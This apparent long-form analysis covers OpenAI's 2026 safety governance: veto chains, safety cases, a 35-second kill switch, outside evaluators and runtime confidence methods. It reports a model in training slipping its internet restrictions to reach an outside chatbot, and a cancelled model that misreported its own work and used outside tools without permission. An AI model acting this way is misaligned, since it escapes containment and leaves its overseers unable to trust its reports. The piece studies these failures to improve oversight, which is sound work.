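Several senior managers review the argument, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, names the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If three approvers would each notice a serious flaw 60 per cent of the time, and they read the argument independently, all three miss the flaw in 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, of cases. If the second and third trust the first, the flaw gets through 40 per cent of the time. The benefit of extra vetoes therefore depends on whether the approvers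 work separately. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes do not all belong to one level of management.

The managers who run the training are also responsible for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants their performance reviews to reflect this. That would give a research lead who otherwise gains only from finishing on time a personal reason to fix weaknesses early. But if incidents hurt managers' reviews, managers also have a reason to classify fewer events as incidents. Mowshowitz wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would give the company more warnings, but it would also give managers more incidents to play down unless the company rewards them for reporting.

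OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Mowshowitz doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but he still wants OpenAI to follow them.

### What was in force by November

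Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. The aspiration had become a process, but the statement doesn't show whether the documents had become more rigorous or whether OpenAI now used the name for documents it already had. Anyone who uses the term should also mention the doubt OpenAI expressed in September.

The November post describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board, which is weaker than saying they must be. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it formal power to delay a release until the model meets safety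 criteria.

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and it monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. It also requires researchers to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A central service called Control Room gives each job an ID and checks that ID whenever the job requests output from a model. Once someone orders a stop, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests are refused.

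An incident on 20 September shows why OpenAI wanted this. A model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the expected automatic stop did not happen. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

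Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped this run, because somebody had acknowledged the alert. Control Room would have helped once a person decided to act, but it does not shorten an argument about whether to act. A better rule would pause the run immediately and require a named person to approve its restart, so that training stays paused during any confusion.

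CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results for Control Room, how often it has stopped a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. The 35-second figure in the title comes from OpenAI itself.

### A launch gate that said no

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns in internal testing. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

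The decision shows that launch reviews at AI companies don't always end in approval. A developer can cancel a model's release shortly before the planned date, even when a competitor is doing well. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, and Mowshowitz thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position.

The refusal was also easier than many because OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for it. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers were not waiting for a replacement, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

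OpenAI's testers also had evidence of a fault, whereas Thiokol's engineers had too little data about cold seals. A gate that stops models with bad test results may still pass a model whose tests could not have revealed the danger. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra has a similar limit, because a new model with the same faults as the old one would show no decline.

The September guidelines can't have caused the refusal either, since they apply to training runs and not to releases. One refusal is also weak evidence of how often the gate works unless OpenAI reports how many models it approved and what doubts remained about them.

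### Dissent before the decision

OpenAI's guidelines include pre-mortems under the heading of dissent. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. Participants are asked to raise concerns, so doing so takes less courage than it did for the Columbia engineers, who feared ridicule. The exercise helps the approver only if the approver receives the answers in the participants' own words and has to reply in writing. Otherwise the objections can be left out, as they were from Thiokol's fax.

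Protecting people who object matters more when the objection is real and unwelcome. News emerged on 1 October, days after the guidelines appeared, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, which relies on AFP and the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The three replied in a letter to the board that they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal was frightening for those who remained. OpenAI denies dismissing employees for voicing concerns, and one of its research managers wrote that he fully agreed with the researchers' recommendations about keeping a model's reasoning open to checking.

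The public facts do not show which account is right. A company can have a good reason to punish a leak, but it can also use a confidentiality rule against a critic. Either way, other employees will judge from the outcome how safe it is to talk to an evaluator. Written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would protect honest dissenters and make a real breach easier to prove.

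### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the access its own employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz goes through the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
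| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

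Apollo's task fits a safety case well because it tests four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo finds one of these false, OpenAI will know which part of its argument failed. Transluce will also see safety case documents, so it can compare OpenAI's claims with what its tests measure.

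The rules on publication are better than those for METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic, which Anthropic could veto. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. But the rule about interviews leaves a gap, because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

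Mowshowitz approves of the choice of evaluators but finds that their access falls well short of Altman's promise. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety procedures. That omission matters because only someone with fuller access could find out whether the people who approved a training run had read the safety case, or whether a doubt in an engineer's message had reached them. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and getting no good answer from colleagues about why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

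OpenAI says it must balance deep access against security and confidentiality. A team with a narrow task may also learn more about its subject than one with broad but undefined access. But OpenAI agreed on the scope in each case, and METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one it got. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, which may make models safer but does not give outsiders an independent check.

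### Approvals that change with experience

The evidence behind an approval may stop being valid long before the approval expires. Engineers can also attach indicators to a safety case, so that what happens in use changes their confidence in a particular claim. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls these safety performance indicators. Each has a measurement, a threshold and a claim that the measurement bears on.

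For the reactor, engineers could record the speed of every real rise in pressure and compare it with the range of speeds in the 4,603 simulated demands. A rise outside that range would be evidence against the claim that the simulated demands resemble real ones, even if the shutdown system worked. UL 4600 calls this kind of early warning a leading indicator. A count of missed shutdowns would be a lagging indicator, because it would increase only after the reactor had been in danger.

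Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such indicators into numbers. They record confidence in each claim as an opinion in subjective logic. Their example is a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 that it performs well enough, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. (They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may be poor.)

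In simulated driving, a monitor checks what share of nearby cones the program missed in each video frame, and counts the frame as a violation if that share is above the threshold. After a fixed number of frames, the monitor converts its tally into a second opinion about whether the indicator holds and combines it with the first. Clean frames raise belief in the claim. Violations turn belief into disbelief without changing the uncertainty, because they are evidence against the claim rather than a lack of evidence for it.

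Ordinary counting would react too slowly. Suppose that 20 of the next 100 frames are violations. Adding these frames to the earlier totals lowers belief in the claim only from 0.956 to 0.950, because the old tests outnumber the new frames. From the new frames alone, the belief that the indicator has failed is 20/102, or about 0.20. A simplified version of the method moves that share of the belief in the claim to disbelief, so belief falls to 0.76 and disbelief rises to 0.24. It would then take about 95 batches of 100 frames without violations to bring belief back to 0.95.

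Herd and Heinemann chose this sharp penalty deliberately and accept that the result departs from standard probability theory. A manager should therefore read 0.76 as a warning, not as a 76 per cent chance that the claim is true. Someone also has to decide in advance how low belief may fall before the approval lapses, because otherwise the system would keep running while the safety case showed belief falling.

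The demonstration has a great advantage over real traffic because the simulator provides the position of every cone. On a real road, a monitor that fails to detect a missed cone will record the frame as free of errors, and confidence will rise because of the failure. The same could happen with an AI model. An indicator based on reported incidents would have counted the months before Anthropic noticed its models' break-ins as evidence of safety. The method also assumes that batches of observations are independent, though consecutive stretches of the same drive share the same weather and roadworks. Developers need to test the monitor itself, for example by planting known failures and counting how many it detects, before they let an absence of reported failures increase confidence.

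### Does the approver understand the argument?

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and other members of the team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case made a further proposal in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They begin by observing that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. They think this is no longer a safe assumption, because companies are in a hurry and an AI model can write a coherent argument that no person has understood.

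Under one proposal, the decision-maker would show an understanding of the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and how that decision is framed. They should be able to explain each of these, reason with it, predict what follows from a change, challenge it and revise it. The results go into a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top-level claim is that the person understands enough to make this decision. The statement also records what the person does not understand and whether that matters.

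The reactor's manager might have to explain why more trials cannot remove the doubt about the simulator. The manager should also be able to predict that if that doubt is 20 per cent instead of 5, the pessimistic estimate for the next demand roughly quadruples, from 0.025 to 0.1. To challenge the argument, the manager might ask about the pipes to the sensors. Someone who had read only "the software passed all its trials" would fail all three tasks.

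A second document explains why the shared understanding is good enough. The people writing it check that the argument is coherent, that facts support it, and that it agrees with outside sources. They also look for simplifications and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision. For example, "Simulated demands resemble real ones" may be true enough for sudden rises in pressure but false for slow ones.

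Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write safety-critical code, and then on the much more speculative argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They played the roles themselves. They report that the exercise changed the decision, the system and the safety argument, and in the robotics example they withdrew a supporting argument about oversight. This result is useful, but it doesn't show whether other people could apply the method, since its inventors usually can. They also devised tests for every combination of topic and ability but had not yet given them to anybody, so they have no evidence that a high score goes with a better decision.

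No one can master every detail of a large AI system, and Barrett and colleagues allow a decision-maker to defer to experts where there is good reason to trust them. But a manager who defers on the tests, the monitoring and the containment has shown only a willingness to sign. The statement should therefore show which parts the manager personally understood, and someone outside the manager's chain of command should ask the questions.

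### What studies of effectiveness can establish

*Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a NASA-sponsored review by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill, covers safety cases in general rather than these newer additions. It draws on more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. For each of seven claimed benefits, it describes how the benefit was supposed to arise and the evidence for and against it.

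Surveying publications and practitioners is a good way to find out what a safety case is meant to do, but it can't measure how much safer a system becomes, because there is no comparison group of similar projects without safety cases. The people interviewed also work with the method, so they have reasons to value it. Habli and his co-authors later called the overall evidence for safety cases weak.

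An external review of DeepMind's safety case provides some evidence about defeaters. The review used the Assurance 2.0 method and doubled the list of known defeaters, but no second team reviewed the same document without the method, so its effect can't be isolated. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on a first reading, so having competent outsiders with time to read the document may have mattered more than the notation.

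An experiment could answer Andrew Rae's 2014 question of whether an explicit argument helps a reviewer find weaknesses. Researchers would take a safety case with a known serious flaw, randomly assign reviewers to read it either as ordinary prose or as a structured argument with defeaters, and count how many in each group found the flaw. They would also need to include a sound safety case, because otherwise a method that made reviewers object to everything would appear to work well.

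If half the reviewers in such a study would find the flaw in the prose version and 70 per cent would find it in the structured one, the study would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Planting several flaws would reduce that number. Students are easier to recruit than experienced safety engineers, but they may miss flaws that depend on knowledge of the plant, such as the pipe that two sensors share.

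### When the procedure becomes a formality

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw its safety reports for 12 model launches. In October 2026 he explained in the Atlantic why he had resigned. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and it had just done both.

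Robinson's view is one former employee's testimony, but he had managed the kind of document that is supposed to prevent the problem. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his argument that people need to look deeper than specific rules and talk about culture. He still values procedure and wants AI companies to have the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear plants and busy airports, but he argues that a rushed company will rush its procedures too.

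Any of these proposals can become a formality. An approver may sign because two colleagues have signed, and somebody may renew an expired approval with one click. The dissent section may say "none" because nobody asked the engineers. A manager could have an AI model draft the Personal Understanding Statement, which would reproduce the problem that Barrett and colleagues set out to solve. Every extra document also leaves less time to read the others, and the Nimrod's safety case went unread even without these additions.

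A company can test whether its approvers catch flaws in a safety case, much as it tests a sandbox. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its containment. It could also occasionally send its approvers a safety case with a planted flaw, such as test results from the wrong version of a model, and record who noticed. If all three approvers passed it, OpenAI would learn that their vetoes offered little protection before a real flaw arrived. It could also publish how many runs its approvers had refused, how many approvals had lapsed and how many dissents had changed a decision. OpenAI would have to explain counts that stayed at zero, although they would not prove that the process was a formality.

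Control Room refuses all requests when it fails, so work stops without anyone needing the courage to stop it. Approvals could have the same default. A job whose safety case has expired would get no more output until a named person renewed it. Managers would feel pressure to renew quickly, but someone would still have to decide to renew.

Internal procedures can't remove the pressure from competitors. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared capability thresholds, which developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. If every developer had to meet the same requirements, each would have less reason to approve its own models without enough scrutiny. Google,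 OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model. A developer would have to stop when it could no longer monitor the model well enough to judge the risk, even if it had found nothing wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist had already acknowledged in early September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. For the threshold to stop anything, developers would have to agree in advance how much harder monitoring can become before they must stop.
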